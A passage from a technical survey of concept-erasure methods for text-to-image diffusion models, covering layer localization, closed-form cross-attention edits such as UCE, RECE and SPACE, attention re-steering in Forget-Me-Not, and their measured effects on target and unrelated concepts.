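| DeepFloyd | 22 | depends on the prompt | depends on the prompt |

OpenJourney, a Stable Diffusion model fine-tuned on images generated by Midjourney, had the same controlling layers as version 1.5. Fine-tuning on new images apparently didn't move them. In DeepFloyd, the controlling layers differed even between two artists, with Van Gogh's style controlled from layer 12 and Monet's from layer 16.

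Five people checked the result by rating 132 pairs of images, one with the swapped prompt and one without, on a scale from 1 (no change) to 5. The main result is that 92.58 percent of ratings were above 1, but that includes even slight changes. For style, 37.5 percent of ratings were 4 or higher and 13.9 percent were 5, so in many cases the swap weakened the style without removing it.

Basu and colleagues made the change permanent with LocoEdit, which solves an equation of the same form as Diff-QuickFix's for the key and value projections of the controlling layers. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, this changes 3.9 million weights, a fifth of all the key and value weights. LocoEdit removed styles about as well as ESD, concept ablation and Diff-QuickFix, but was slightly worse at removing objects. On 320 ordinary prompts, the CLIP score after a LocoEdit style edit was 29.99, compared with 30.04 for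 the unedited model and 29.61 for Diff-QuickFix.

They also compared editing only the controlling layers with editing all the layers. The smaller edit gave correct images for some objects and facts where the larger one failed, but they showed only example images and gave no count of successes.

Finding the layers that control a concept does not help if the edit doesn't suit their input. In DeepFloyd, swapping prompts located these layers, but applying LocoEdit to them produced meaningless images. LocoEdit remaps only the vector of the last subject token. That is usually enough with a CLIP encoder, but DeepFloyd's T5 encoder also puts information about the concept in other tokens.

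### Why restoring a layer and editing it are different tests

In tracing experiments on Stable Diffusion, cross-attention appeared mostly unimportant, but swapping the prompt fed to two of the model's cross-attention layers weakens or removes a style. UCE, which permanently edits cross-attention, also removes styles at a high rate.

These results are compatible because restoration tests whether one layer is enough to bring a concept back while the rest of the model runs on a corrupted prompt. Suppose a style reaches the image through layers 8 and 9 together. Restoring either layer alone won't bring the style back, so both look unimportant in tracing, even though editing both could still remove the style.

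Restoration also doesn't distinguish layers where information enters from layers where it is merely present. The first self-attention layer of the U-Net, which was causal for style, comes before every cross-attention layer, so no text has entered the U-Net at that denoising step when it runs. Any trace of Van Gogh in its activations must therefore come from the partly denoised picture, where cross-attention put it in earlier steps. Restoring the layer copies in features of a picture that already has the style.

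A 2023 experiment by Basu and colleagues fits this reading. They restored one convolutional block and replaced the whole prompt with noise in every cross-attention layer after it. The requested object still appeared, so the block's activations were enough to produce it without usable text in the later layers.

For an edit to work, the layer's input must also differ between the target and everything else, so that new weights can change the target without affecting the rest, and the model must not be able to produce the concept easily without that layer. A closed-form edit also requires inputs that are known in advance. The cross-attention key and value projections meet this condition, but the U-Net's self-attention layers don't, because their inputs change with the image at every step.

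Basu and colleagues (2024) argued that editing a U-Net at its causal layers would require changing all of them, since each can restore the concept by itself. This is true if the goal is to make the U-Net unable to draw the concept. Word-bound erasure doesn't require changing them all, because later layers can't pass on a style that cross-attention never added to the picture.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits to a language model work best at the layers where tracing locates a fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, and then overwrote each fact at different layers using ROME, a closed-form edit of a single layer. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 percent. The same layers were better for editing for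 nearly every fact, regardless of where tracing had located it.

Erasing a fact instead of replacing it made little difference. Across five versions of the task and four editing methods, tracing explained at most 3.2 percent more of the variation in editing success. Hase and colleagues suggest that a transformer builds up information over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. ROME succeeded at almost every layer they tried.

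Their results cover short factual sentences in two language models, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for image models. Diff-QuickFix's edit worked only at the traced layer, which looks like a counterexample. But tracing identified the same layer of the text encoder for every attribute, so that experiment can't show whether tracing predicts the best place to edit for a particular concept. LocoEdit also removed styles about as well from the same model by editing layers that tracing had not identified.

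Other successful methods intervene elsewhere in the model. *ActErase* (2026) overwrites activations in the feed-forward layers during generation, without changing any weights, and reports that this preserves image quality better than changing the attention layers. Even within one component, the layer to train can differ from the layer that supplies the training target. Lee and colleagues train only the text encoder's first block, but they got the best balance when they took the target from its last layers.

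### The layer found depends on the question asked

All the methods so far trace something the prompt names. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, instead looked for the layers where Stable Diffusion 1.5 determines what the prompt leaves open, such as whether "a photo of a person" will show a man or a woman. They generated images from such prompts, labeled them with a classifier, and trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations to predict the label. Predictions were generally more accurate after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers.

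Likewise, tracing the word "naked" may find different layers from those that matter for nudity that the prompt didn't request. However, Zaleska and colleagues tested social biases, not erasure.

Their results also show that layers that suit one method can be a poor choice for another. They measured bias as the distance from a target mix of men and women, and the original model scored 0.564. Shifting the activations of a few selected self-attention layers during generation cut this distance to 0.087, while fine-tuning only selected layers cut it to just 0.535. An earlier fine-tuning method reached 0.050 but reduced image quality more.

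### Localization in diffusion transformers

Newer denoisers are stacks of similar transformer blocks, so fine-tuning one means choosing which blocks to train. Zarei, Basu and colleagues studied three of these denoisers in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025): PixArt-α with 28 blocks, SANA with 10 and FLUX with 57. Unlike FLUX, PixArt-α and SANA still take in the text through cross-attention.

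They measured how much each of the concept's tokens adds to the image in each block. For token $j$ and image location $i$, the contribution is

$$\Big\|\sum_{h} a_{ij}^{h}\, v_j^{h}\, W_O^{h}\Big\|_2 ,$$

where $h$ runs over the attention heads, $a$ is the attention weight, $v$ is the token's value vector and $W_O$ is the output projection. Unlike an attention map, this measure also counts what the token adds at each location. They averaged it over locations, prompts and random seeds, and ranked the blocks. To check the ranking, they gave the top blocks a neutral prompt, as LocoGen does.

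The number of blocks needed varied a lot. In PixArt-α, swapping the prompt in four blocks removed about 80 percent of artists' styles, but Picasso's needed six to eight and Van Gogh's about 12. In FLUX, copyrighted characters depended on few blocks and animals on many. The ranking doesn't show how many blocks a concept needs, so an engineer still has to generate images and score them to find out.

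The ranking also doesn't always find the best blocks. Zarei and colleagues compared it with trying every run of six neighbouring blocks in PixArt-α. They used a metric made for artistic style, where they consider CLIP less reliable. The best run lowered the score by 0.081, and the blocks chosen by the ranking lowered it by 0.070, which is 86 percent of the effect with about a twenty-eighth of the work.

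They then tested erasure, but only in PixArt-α. They used the concept-ablation objective to erase 30 artists' styles, training either the five top-ranked blocks or the whole model. After 200 steps, both approaches had removed the styles to a similar degree. Training only the five blocks did less damage to other styles and to general image quality, ran 15 to 20 percent faster, and used about 30 percent less memory.

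Even that benefit may come from training fewer blocks rather than from choosing the right ones, because changing far fewer weights could by itself limit the damage. Comparing the five top-ranked blocks with all 28 can't separate the two explanations.

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses finer units and covers both U-Nets and transformers. Its method, CeFlune, treats every linear module (a single weight matrix with its bias) as a candidate. It records each module's response over all denoising steps, once with a prompt for the concept and once with an empty prompt, and averages the responses over several seeds. It then trains only the modules whose two series of responses aren't significantly correlated.

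The empty prompt is a crude baseline because a module that responds to any text might pass the test. Zarei and colleagues, by contrast, measured only the concept's own tokens. Still, Li and colleagues report that CeFlune achieves a favourable balance of erasure and preservation compared with up to 15 earlier methods, and the lowest average attack success rate under five kinds of attack. Its lead can't be attributed to localization alone, because CeFlune also has its own training objective. One of the objective's four terms pulls the selected modules' responses to the concept toward the original model's responses to an empty prompt.

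Developers can also skip the separate search for layers that carry the concept. *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (2025) describes a method for FLUX that learns a mask to switch off some of the model's neurons, using a loss computed only on the final image. The erasure objective determines which neurons are switched off, so developers don't have to assume that the neurons that carry a concept are the best ones to change.

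Engineers who rank layers first can easily test that assumption by training three versions of the model under the conditions of the minimum test sheet. They can train the top-ranked layers in one version, an equal number of randomly chosen layers of the same type in another, and the lowest-ranked layers in the third. If all three perform alike at the same level of removal, the ranking's only benefit was a smaller edit.

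## Updating only the cross-attention layers

Many methods edit all 16 cross-attention layers at once instead of searching for the ones tied to a concept. They do this because a prompt enters the U-Net only through these layers' key and value projections.

### Why the erasure follows the words

Suppose an edit adds a matrix $\Delta W$ to a key or value projection $W$. The output for a token with text vector $c$, written as a column, changes from $Wc$ to $Wc+\Delta Wc$. If $\Delta Wc$ is zero for all 77 vectors of a prompt, and for those of the empty prompt used in guidance, every cross-attention layer gets the same keys and values as before. The edited model generates exactly the same image from the same starting noise, even if that image contains the erased concept.

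The edit therefore affects a prompt only if $\Delta W$ changes that prompt's vectors. For a Van Gogh edit, these are mainly prompts that contain his name. The rest of the U-Net can still generate images in his style, but using his name in a prompt no longer produces them.

Erasing a phrase can also affect prompts that use different words, because the text encoder can give similar vectors to phrases with similar meanings. Gandikota and colleagues erased five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, such as "A famous landmark of Paris", and then prompted the model for the tower by name. The tower appeared in 38 of 100 images on average, down from 79.

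### Gradient training: ESD-x

ESD-x applies the ESD loss to the cross-attention layers and freezes everything else. Training runs for the usual 1,000 steps with the Adam optimizer and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$.

This version also trains the query and output projections. Neither takes the text vectors as direct input, so changing these projections can affect any prompt, including ones unrelated to the target.

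Gandikota and colleagues tested ESD-x on four modern artists and the series *Ajin: Demi-Human* in a study with 13 participants. For each rating, participants saw five real works by an artist and a sixth image, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made the sixth. They gave an average of 170 ratings each.

| Source of the extra image | Rating | Rating when a different artist was erased |
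|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 3.21 | – |
| ESD-x | 1.12 | 2.92 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (steers generation, no weight change) | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Artist's name as a negative prompt | 2.22 | 2.44 |
| Real work by the same artist | 3.85 | – |
| Real work by a similar artist | 3.16 | – |

ESD-x removed the styles thoroughly. Its images scored far below real works by similar artists, so it removed much more than what distinguishes each artist from similar ones. This is consistent with a training loss that pushes the model away from the style without specifying a replacement. Ratings for artists who weren't erased fell from 3.21 to 2.92. The 95 percent margins are 0.15 and 0.18, so this small drop is probably real, although the ratings came from only 13 people and so aren't independent. The study didn't test prompts that don't name an artist.

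A second measurement shows more interference with other styles. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten styles and compared images from the original and edited models using LPIPS, a distance that approximates how different two images look to people. The distance averaged 0.38 for the erased style and 0.21 for other styles, so the other styles changed more than half as much as the target. A style can still be recognizable after such a change, which may be why the participants noticed so little.

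### The closed-form edit: UCE

Keys and values depend on text vectors that are known before any image exists, so an engineer can solve for new projections directly. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, did this with UCE. Let $E$ be the concepts to erase, each with a vector $c_i$ and an anchor vector $c_i^*$, and let $P$ be the concepts to preserve, with vectors $c_j$. UCE looks for a matrix $W$ that treats each target as the original matrix $W'$ treated its anchor, and treats the preserved concepts as before:

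$$\min_W\ \sum_{i\in E}\|Wc_i-W'c_i^*\|_2^2+\sum_{j\in P}\|Wc_j-W'c_j\|_2^2 .$$

This is a least-squares problem. At the minimum, the gradient with respect to $W$ is zero:

$$\sum_{i\in E}(Wc_i-W'c_i^*)\,c_i^{\top}+\sum_{j\in P}(Wc_j-W'c_j)\,c_j^{\top}=0 .$$

Moving the terms with $W'$ to the right gives

$$W\Big(\sum_{i\in E} c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{j\in P} c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)=W'\Big(\sum_{i\in E} c_i^*c_i^{\top}+\sum_{j\in P} c_jc_j^{\top}\Big),$$

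and multiplying by the inverse of the left bracket gives the solution:

$$W=W'M,\qquad M=\Big(\sum_{i\in E} c_i^*c_i^{\top}+\sum_{j\in P} c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i\in E} c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{j\in P} c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

The matrix $M$ contains only text vectors, so it is the same for all 32 key and value matrices. UCE therefore has the same effect as multiplying every text vector by one 768-by-768 matrix before it reaches the cross-attention layers.

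The inverse exists only if the listed vectors span all 768 dimensions, and each concept adds at most one dimension. UCE therefore also preserves the 768 coordinate directions, which adds a multiple of the identity matrix to both brackets. When a name has several tokens, UCE maps the target's last token to the anchor's last token. The anchor is typically "art" for an artist and the empty prompt for nudity.

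Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, without listing any concepts to preserve. A classifier's accuracy on the erased object fell from 78.2 to 2.6 percent on average, while its accuracy on the other nine rose slightly, from 78.2 to 79.8 percent. But the ten objects, which include a French horn, a golf ball and a parachute, are so different from one another that the test can't show whether erasing one damages similar objects.

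In harder tests, they erased some of 1,000 artists and listed the rest as preserved. With 100 erased, the CLIP score on COCO captions was 30.08, compared with 31.32 for the original model. With 500 erased, the score fell to 21.06 and the FID rose from 14.49 to 72.40. When UCE erased ten artists, interference with artists on neither list nearly vanished only when the preserved list had at least 500 names.

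### How interference arises: a worked example

A case with two dimensions shows why unlisted concepts move. Let the original matrix be the identity, so that each vector's output is the vector itself. The target is $(1,0)$, its anchor is $(0,1)$, and $(0.6,0.8)$ is preserved. Two independent vectors already span two dimensions, so the extra identity term isn't necessary. The formula gives

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\1.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.75\\1&0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

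This matrix sends $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ and leaves $(0.6,0.8)$ where it was, as required. But consider an unlisted neighbour at $(0.8,0.6)$:

$$W\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.45\\0.95\end{pmatrix}.$$

The neighbour moves because it equals 0.35 times the target plus 0.75 times the preserved vector. The matrix is linear and the preserved vector's output stays fixed, so the neighbour's output shifts by 35 percent of the target's shift. If the preserved vector had been $(0,1)$, which is at right angles to the target, the neighbour's output would have shifted by 80 percent of it. The best concepts to preserve are therefore those close to the ones at risk.

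Adding the neighbour to the preserved list shrinks its move from 35 to 21 percent of the target's. But two dimensions can't satisfy three requirements exactly, so least squares spreads the error across all three. The first preserved vector now moves from $(0.6,0.8)$ to $(0.76,0.64)$, and the target lands at $(0.07,0.93)$ instead of on its anchor. Real text vectors have 768 dimensions, which allows more requirements to be met exactly, but the test with 1,000 artists had more requirements than dimensions.

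*SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removes the compromise by allowing only edits with $\Delta Wc_j=0$ for every listed concept. These edits lie in the null space of the preserved vectors. Each independent vector on the list takes away one dimension in which the edit can act. In the example, preserving both vectors would leave none, so no edit would be possible. SPEED therefore shortens the list by dropping concepts that an edit would barely affect. It can erase 100 concepts in five seconds.

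### RECE: searching for what the edit missed

In the worked example, the target vector no longer produces $(1,0)$, but the vector $(-0.33,1.33)$ now does. In UCE generally, if $M$ has an inverse, feeding $M^{-1}c$ to the edited U-Net gives exactly the keys and values that $c$ gave before the edit, so the erased concept is still available from a different input.

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, built their method RECE on a search for such inputs. It works in four steps:

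1. Erase the concept with UCE.
2. Find the vector $c'$ that comes closest to reproducing the original keys and values of the target $c$ in the edited model.
3. Erase $c'$ as well, with the same formula and the same anchor.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The search in step 2 also has a closed-form solution. With $k$ running over the key and value matrices, it minimizes

$$\sum_k\|W_k c'-W'_k c\|_2^2+\lambda\|c'\|_2^2,$$

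which gives

$$c'=\Big(\lambda I+\sum_k W_k^{\top}W_k\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_k W_k^{\top}W'_k\Big)c .$$

The term with $\lambda$ keeps the vector $c'$ short, so it contributes less to the next edit and does less damage. Without this term, the edited model generated worse images for unrelated prompts.

Gong and colleagues fed the vectors found in successive rounds back to the model. The first three vectors still produced nudity, but later ones didn't, so further rounds would only have harmed other content. On the I2P prompts, the original model produced 646 exposed body parts, compared with 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. The FID against the original model's images rose only from 1.82 with UCE to 2.82 with RECE, and the edit took 3.4 seconds with RECE instead of 1.2 with UCE.

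Erasing more vectors also interferes more with other concepts. UCE left garbage trucks recognizable in 14.8 percent of images. RECE reduced this to zero, but accuracy on the other nine kinds of object fell from 78.7 to 65.4 percent.

### Concept Pinpoint Eraser: making the edit depend on the prompt

All these edits add a fixed matrix to each projection. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate*, argue that no fixed matrix can spare everything else. They model the vectors of the remaining concepts as clusters. For a vector $e$ from a cluster with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the expected squared change is

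$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W e\|_2^2=\|\Delta W\mu\|_2^2+\sigma^2\|\Delta W\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\Delta W\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $\Delta W$. A null-space edit can make the first term zero for listed concepts. The second term stays positive for any edit, and removing the target requires a $\Delta W$ that is large enough to change its output.

In the worked example, the edit doesn't move $(0.6,0.8)$, but the squared entries of $\Delta W$ sum to 3.125. If versions of that concept in different prompts vary by 0.1 in each direction, the edit typically moves them by about 0.18.

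The argument is limited because real text vectors may vary in only a few directions, which an edit could avoid. The formula is also used to compute an upper bound on the change in a layer's output, and damage may not occur even when that bound is high.

Concept Pinpoint Eraser leaves the original projections unchanged and adds a small module to each. The module computes a change and multiplies it by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 for each token. The gate has its own attention step, in which tokens exchange information, so it can open for "Bill Clinton" and stay shut for "Bill Murray" though both contain "Bill". The cross-attention layers share the weights that recognize the concept, and each erased concept adds less than 0.01 percent to the model's size.

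Training uses three losses. The erasing loss pulls the target's keys and values toward those of an anchor. The anchoring loss penalizes any change to similar concepts that should stay. The third applies the erasing loss to vectors optimized to bring the target back, which are updated during training.

Lee and colleagues erased 50 celebrities at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used a face detector to count how often the images showed the right person:

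| Method | 50 erased celebrities recognized | 100 other celebrities recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 91.4% | 90.9% |
| ESD-x | 7.3% | 10.4% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 34.4% |
| MACE | 3.3% | 84.6% |
| Concept Pinpoint Eraser | 0.4% | 88.3% |

ESD-x barely affected other artists when it erased one, but here it destroyed the model's ability to generate nearly all the other celebrities. UCE also did much worse than in its own paper. After erasing 100 artists with UCE, Lee and colleagues measured a CLIP score of 19.17 on COCO captions, while Gandikota and colleagues reported 30.08 for the same number of artists. The two groups may have used different lists of concepts to preserve, or different weights on the two terms of UCE's objective. With a gap this large, an engineer can't rely on either figure for a new set of concepts.

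Lee and colleagues also tested their method with one part removed at a time. Without the gate, recognition of other celebrities fell from 88.3 to 84.0 percent, and the CLIP score for artists' styles fell from 29.0 to 25.6. Without the anchoring loss, recognition of other celebrities fell further, to 72.5 percent, but the score for styles only fell to 28.1. So the gate mostly protected concepts distant from the erased one, while the anchoring loss mostly protected closely related ones. A fixed matrix trained with the other two parts did tolerably well on celebrities, which weakens the case that a gate is essential for them.

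The gate also makes the erasure easy to undo. An engineer can merge a fixed $\Delta W$ into the original weights, but a change that depends on the prompt has to remain a separate module. Anyone who has the files can delete that module and get the original model back.

### SPACE: sparse edits for larger models

Closed-form edits work less well on SDXL, whose key and value matrices have far more weights. In *Empty SPACE*, Novello and Tonello (2026) suggest that the extra weights let a concept's information spread out, and that the usual solution makes tiny changes everywhere. Their method, SPACE, adds a penalty to the UCE objective equal to $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $W$.

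Absolute values have a kink at zero, so a single equation no longer gives the answer. SPACE alternates between two operations, with a momentum term to speed up progress. It first takes a gradient step on the UCE objective and then shrinks every weight toward zero by a fixed amount $\alpha$:

$$w\ \leftarrow\ \operatorname{sgn}(w)\,\max(|w|-\alpha,\,0).$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, for example, a weight of 0.25 becomes 0.15 and a weight of 0.05 becomes zero. After 1,000 rounds, which take less than two minutes and 8 GB of memory, 80 to 90 percent of the key and value weights are zero. The compressed weights take up 188 MB instead of 630 MB.

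The results for erasing Van Gogh from SDXL are mixed. The table shows how often a CLIP-based classifier recognized each style:

| Method | Van Gogh (erased) | Monet | Picasso | Warhol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| UCE | 86% | 94% | 98% | 96% |
| SPEED | 92% | 94% | 100% | 96% |
| Concept ablation | 76% | 88% | 82% | 92% |
| SPACE | 72% | 88% | 58% | 74% |

SPACE removed Van Gogh's style most thoroughly, but it damaged Picasso's even more. Concept ablation, which uses gradient training, removed almost as much and did less damage, though it took 17 minutes. All the scores are even numbers, which suggests about 50 images per style, so a 4-point gap means little, but the 24-point gap for Picasso is harder to dismiss.

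The damage makes sense because the penalty applies to $W$ itself rather than to the change in $W$. SPACE therefore zeroes weights that every prompt uses, and later rounds have to restore the preserved concepts with the weights that remain. Novello and Tonello found that stopping as soon as the weights were sparse left Monet and Dalí badly damaged, even though both were on the preserved list. They also found that setting $\lambda$ too high erased other styles along with the target.

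The SPACE experiments did show that sparsity was responsible for the stronger removal. Without the sparsity penalty ($\lambda=0$), 1,000 rounds gave almost the same images as UCE, and increasing the weight of UCE's erasing term ruined images, with no usable setting in between. For nudity, 61 of SDXL's images on 142 prompts contained exposed body parts, compared with 37 after UCE, 23 after RECE and 16 after SPACE. SPACE's target phrase in this test was "nude woman", while UCE's was "nudity" because UCE did worse with the more specific phrase.

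### How failure shows

The first sign of failure is that the model still generates the concept when a prompt words it differently. A description or a misspelling can produce vectors that the edit barely changes. When prompts don't mention nudity, ESD-x removes less of it than training the rest of the U-Net does. Someone can also optimize a prompt to produce such vectors.

An edit can also miss part of a concept because of the word it targets. In 60 images that the original model drew from the prompt "nudity", Gong and colleagues counted 89 exposed female body parts and one male. Edits aimed at that word also removed more female nudity than male. On the I2P prompts, UCE cut female nudity by 82 percent and male nudity by 52 percent. RECE cut them by 96 and 82 percent, but a gap remained because its search starts from the same word.

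The other sign is that closely related concepts change. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) write in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* that weak closed-form edits leave traces of the concept while strong ones degrade images, and that the distortion builds up when developers erase one concept after another. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) presents a fix called CARE, which estimates how much of the target's direction in the value vectors is shared with concepts that should stay, and removes less of the shared part. Visually similar concepts remain difficult for CARE too.

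Engineers can look for related concepts that an edit might damage before they generate any images. In SPEED, Li and colleagues compute an edit without a list of concepts to preserve, then measure how far it moves each of the other concepts, $\|\Delta W c_j\|^2$. SPEED uses this number to decide which concepts to preserve, but it can also be used to rank thousands of names for testing. A large shift in a key or value doesn't always change the picture visibly, so the names at the top of the ranking still need test images.

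## Training the model to stop attending to a concept's words

UCE and similar methods recalculate the keys and values that a concept's name produces. *Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced attention re-steering, which instead trains the U-Net until image locations give the name almost no weight, whatever its value vector contains. The only training signal is the attention maps of the concept's tokens.

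### The training loop

Training needs a few images of the concept, real or generated, and prompts that name it. For nudity, Zhang and colleagues used eight images that the model had generated itself. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick one of the images, a prompt and a random denoising step $t$.
2. Add the amount of noise that belongs to that step, $x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$. Here $x_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as the noise level rises.
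3. Run the U-Net on $x_t$ with the prompt and keep the attention maps of every cross-attention layer.
4. Add up the squared weights in the maps of the concept's tokens.
5. Change the U-Net's weights to reduce that sum.

With $A_t$ for the set of all attention maps and $n$ for the positions of the concept's tokens in the prompt, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{a\in A_t}\big\|a^{[n]}\big\|_2^2 .$$

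The loop repeats until the concept is gone. The algorithm sets no threshold for this, so the engineer must judge from test images when to stop.

ESD and concept ablation compare noise predictions and don't constrain the attention maps. Attention re-steering instead constrains the maps. The U-Net still predicts the noise in step 3, but the loss doesn't use that prediction, so nothing in the training rewards the model for producing good images.

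The loss also has no anchor concept. The 2024 workshop version of *Forget-Me-Not* presents this as an advantage, because the model falls back on its other associations with the prompt instead of a replacement chosen by the user. The prompt "James Bond" mostly produced Daniel Craig, and after the model forgot Craig, it drew other Bond actors. "A photo of a mango" had produced dogs, apparently because many pets have that name, and re-steering brought back the fruit. But the fallback is hard to predict. Of four published examples for the prompt "a photo of naked", two became clothed people, one a group of smiling women, and one a scene with nobody in it.

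The attention loss provides gradients to fewer weights than a noise-prediction loss does. Each attention map is computed from its layer's queries and keys. A layer's value and output projections affect only the maps of later layers, by changing the image features those layers use to compute queries. In the last cross-attention layer, these projections affect no map, so they receive no gradient and don't change.

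### Learning a token for the concept first

Some concepts have no clear name, or a name with several meanings. For these, Zhang and colleagues added an optional first step, textual inversion, which keeps the model frozen and searches for a new token embedding that makes the model reproduce the reference images. The re-steering loss then targets this learned token instead of an ordinary word.

In the published examples, edits that used the learned token often preserved more of the original poses and details, presumably because a word such as a person's name also has meanings that the engineer doesn't want to remove.

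With "airplane", however, re-steering the learned token failed to erase the concept, although re-steering the word itself worked with the same settings. Zhang and colleagues suspect that suppressing attention to that particular token quickly damages the model's general ability to generate images, but they didn't test this. An engineer who uses the optional step should therefore also run the version without it, which takes little time.

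### Where the attention goes instead

The attention weights at each image location add up to one, so lowering one token's weight raises the others. Suppose a short prompt has four tokens with these scores at one location:

| Token | Score before | Weight before | Score after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Ordinary word | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Concept's name | 2 | 0.61 | −4 | 0.004 |
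| End marker | 1 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.57 |

Training has lowered the name's attention score to −4, so its attention weight is close to zero. The loss at this location is nearly as low as it can go. But the end marker's weight has risen from 0.22 to 0.57, and the text encoder computed the end marker's vector from the whole prompt, including the name.

Suppose the name's value vector contains one unit of the concept and the end marker's contains half a unit. Before training, the location receives $0.61+0.5\times0.22=0.72$ units. After training, it receives about 0.29 units, or 40 percent of the original amount, which classifier-free guidance can amplify.

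The loss also has less effect as the name's attention weight falls. If that weight is $a$, the gradient of $a^2$ with respect to the name's score is $2a^2(1-a)$, which is 0.29 at a weight of 0.61 but only 0.018 at a weight of 0.1. Locations where the name has a small weight therefore barely contribute to training.

Experiments on Stable Diffusion support the idea that the end marker is a second route for the concept. The model fills the unused positions of a prompt with copies of the end marker, so a short prompt has about 70 of them. In *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't*, Li, van de Weijer and colleagues (2024) used the prompt "a man without glasses", which usually produces a man with glasses. The glasses remained when they set only the vector for "glasses" to zero, and also when they set only the end markers' vectors to zero. The glasses disappeared only when both were zero, so either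 route was enough by itself to produce them.

Li and colleagues also replaced every word's vector in a longer prompt with a copy of one end marker's vector. The model still drew an image with similar content.

In *TRCE*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) found the same for nudity. They set the end markers' attention maps to zero while generating from the prompt "a photo of woman without clothes", and the model drew a clothed woman. When they left just one or two end markers active, the nudity came back. Both experiments used only a few example prompts, but they test the mechanism directly by switching each route off.

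The obvious remedy is to include the end marker in the loss, which the instructions for the Forget-Me-Not code, copied on the software directory ecosyste.ms, list as an option. If training pushed the end marker's score to −4 as well, the start marker and the ordinary word would each get a weight of 0.49 in the example. The start marker comes before every word, so its vector contains nothing about the concept. But every prompt has end markers, so a model that gives them less weight in general will lose information about other prompts too. Li and colleagues saw a related problem when they set both the word and the end markers to zero, which often changed other parts of the image.

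### Speed, memorization scores and the choice of weights

Re-steering erased some concepts, such as Elon Musk, in 35 training steps and about 30 seconds, compared with 1,000 steps for ESD. The right number of steps and learning rate vary by concept, and finding them can take longer than the training. Zhang and colleagues also report that the method has trouble with abstract concepts.

To measure forgetting, they introduced a memorization score. They used textual inversion to find the token that best reproduces a set of images of, say, Elon Musk, once with the original model and once with the edited one. The score is the cosine similarity between the text encoder's output for that token and its output for the name "Elon Musk". A lower score means that the name and the images have moved apart. These are averages over five runs:

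| Concept | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 0.916 | 0.684 |
| Apple | 0.696 | 0.493 |
| Google | 0.940 | 0.811 |
| Mickey Mouse | 0.948 | 0.836 |
| Elon Musk | 0.943 | 0.848 |
| Zebra | 0.972 | 0.899 |
| Horse | 0.877 | 0.808 |

Every score fell, with the largest drop for Van Gogh and the smallest for horses. But it is unclear how large a drop matters, because the table has no scores for concepts that were meant to stay or for other erasure methods. The model may also still be able to draw a concept with a low score. The procedure searches for a token that reproduces the concept's images, and the score is low if that token is far from the concept's name, even if it reproduces the images well. The score therefore measures whether the concept's words still produce its images, which matches the stated aim of separating a concept's prompts from its visual content.

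The evidence on interference is mostly visual. After fine-tuning erased both Elon Musk and Taylor Swift from one model, the model still generated good images of Bill Gates, Emma Watson, and ordinary men and women, though pose and style changed slightly for Bill Gates and "man".

Zhang and colleagues also compared training the whole U-Net with training only its cross-attention layers. Both methods could make the model forget a concept, but training the whole U-Net made the model break down after fewer steps. With "broccoli", it broke down before it had finished forgetting the concept.

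The loss probably explains this collapse. A model can lower its attention to "broccoli" by changing the key for that word, or by distorting the image features until no query matches the key. When every layer is trainable, the model can do either, and the loss doesn't penalize the distortion. ESD and concept ablation use noise-prediction losses, which would penalize it, so this collapse is poor evidence against training the whole U-Net with those methods.

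Both versions also used the same settings except for the number of steps, so a learning rate that was too high for the whole U-Net could explain some of the fragility.

### What outside tests found

In *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) attacked several erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, including Forget-Me-Not's, by putting a few optimized tokens in front of a prompt for the erased concept. They were testing AdvUnlearn, their own method of training against such attacks. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) and the FID on COCO captions. The unedited model's FID is 16.70.

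| Erased concept | ASR, Forget-Me-Not | ASR, ESD | FID, Forget-Me-Not | FID, ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 52% | 36% | 16.59 | 18.71 |
| Church | 96% | 60% | 16.49 | 20.95 |
| Garbage truck | 100% | 26% | 16.14 | 24.81 |
| Parachute | 100% | 58% | 16.72 | 21.40 |
| Tench (a fish) | 100% | 48% | 16.45 | 18.12 |
| Nudity | 98% | 73% | 16.86 | 18.18 |

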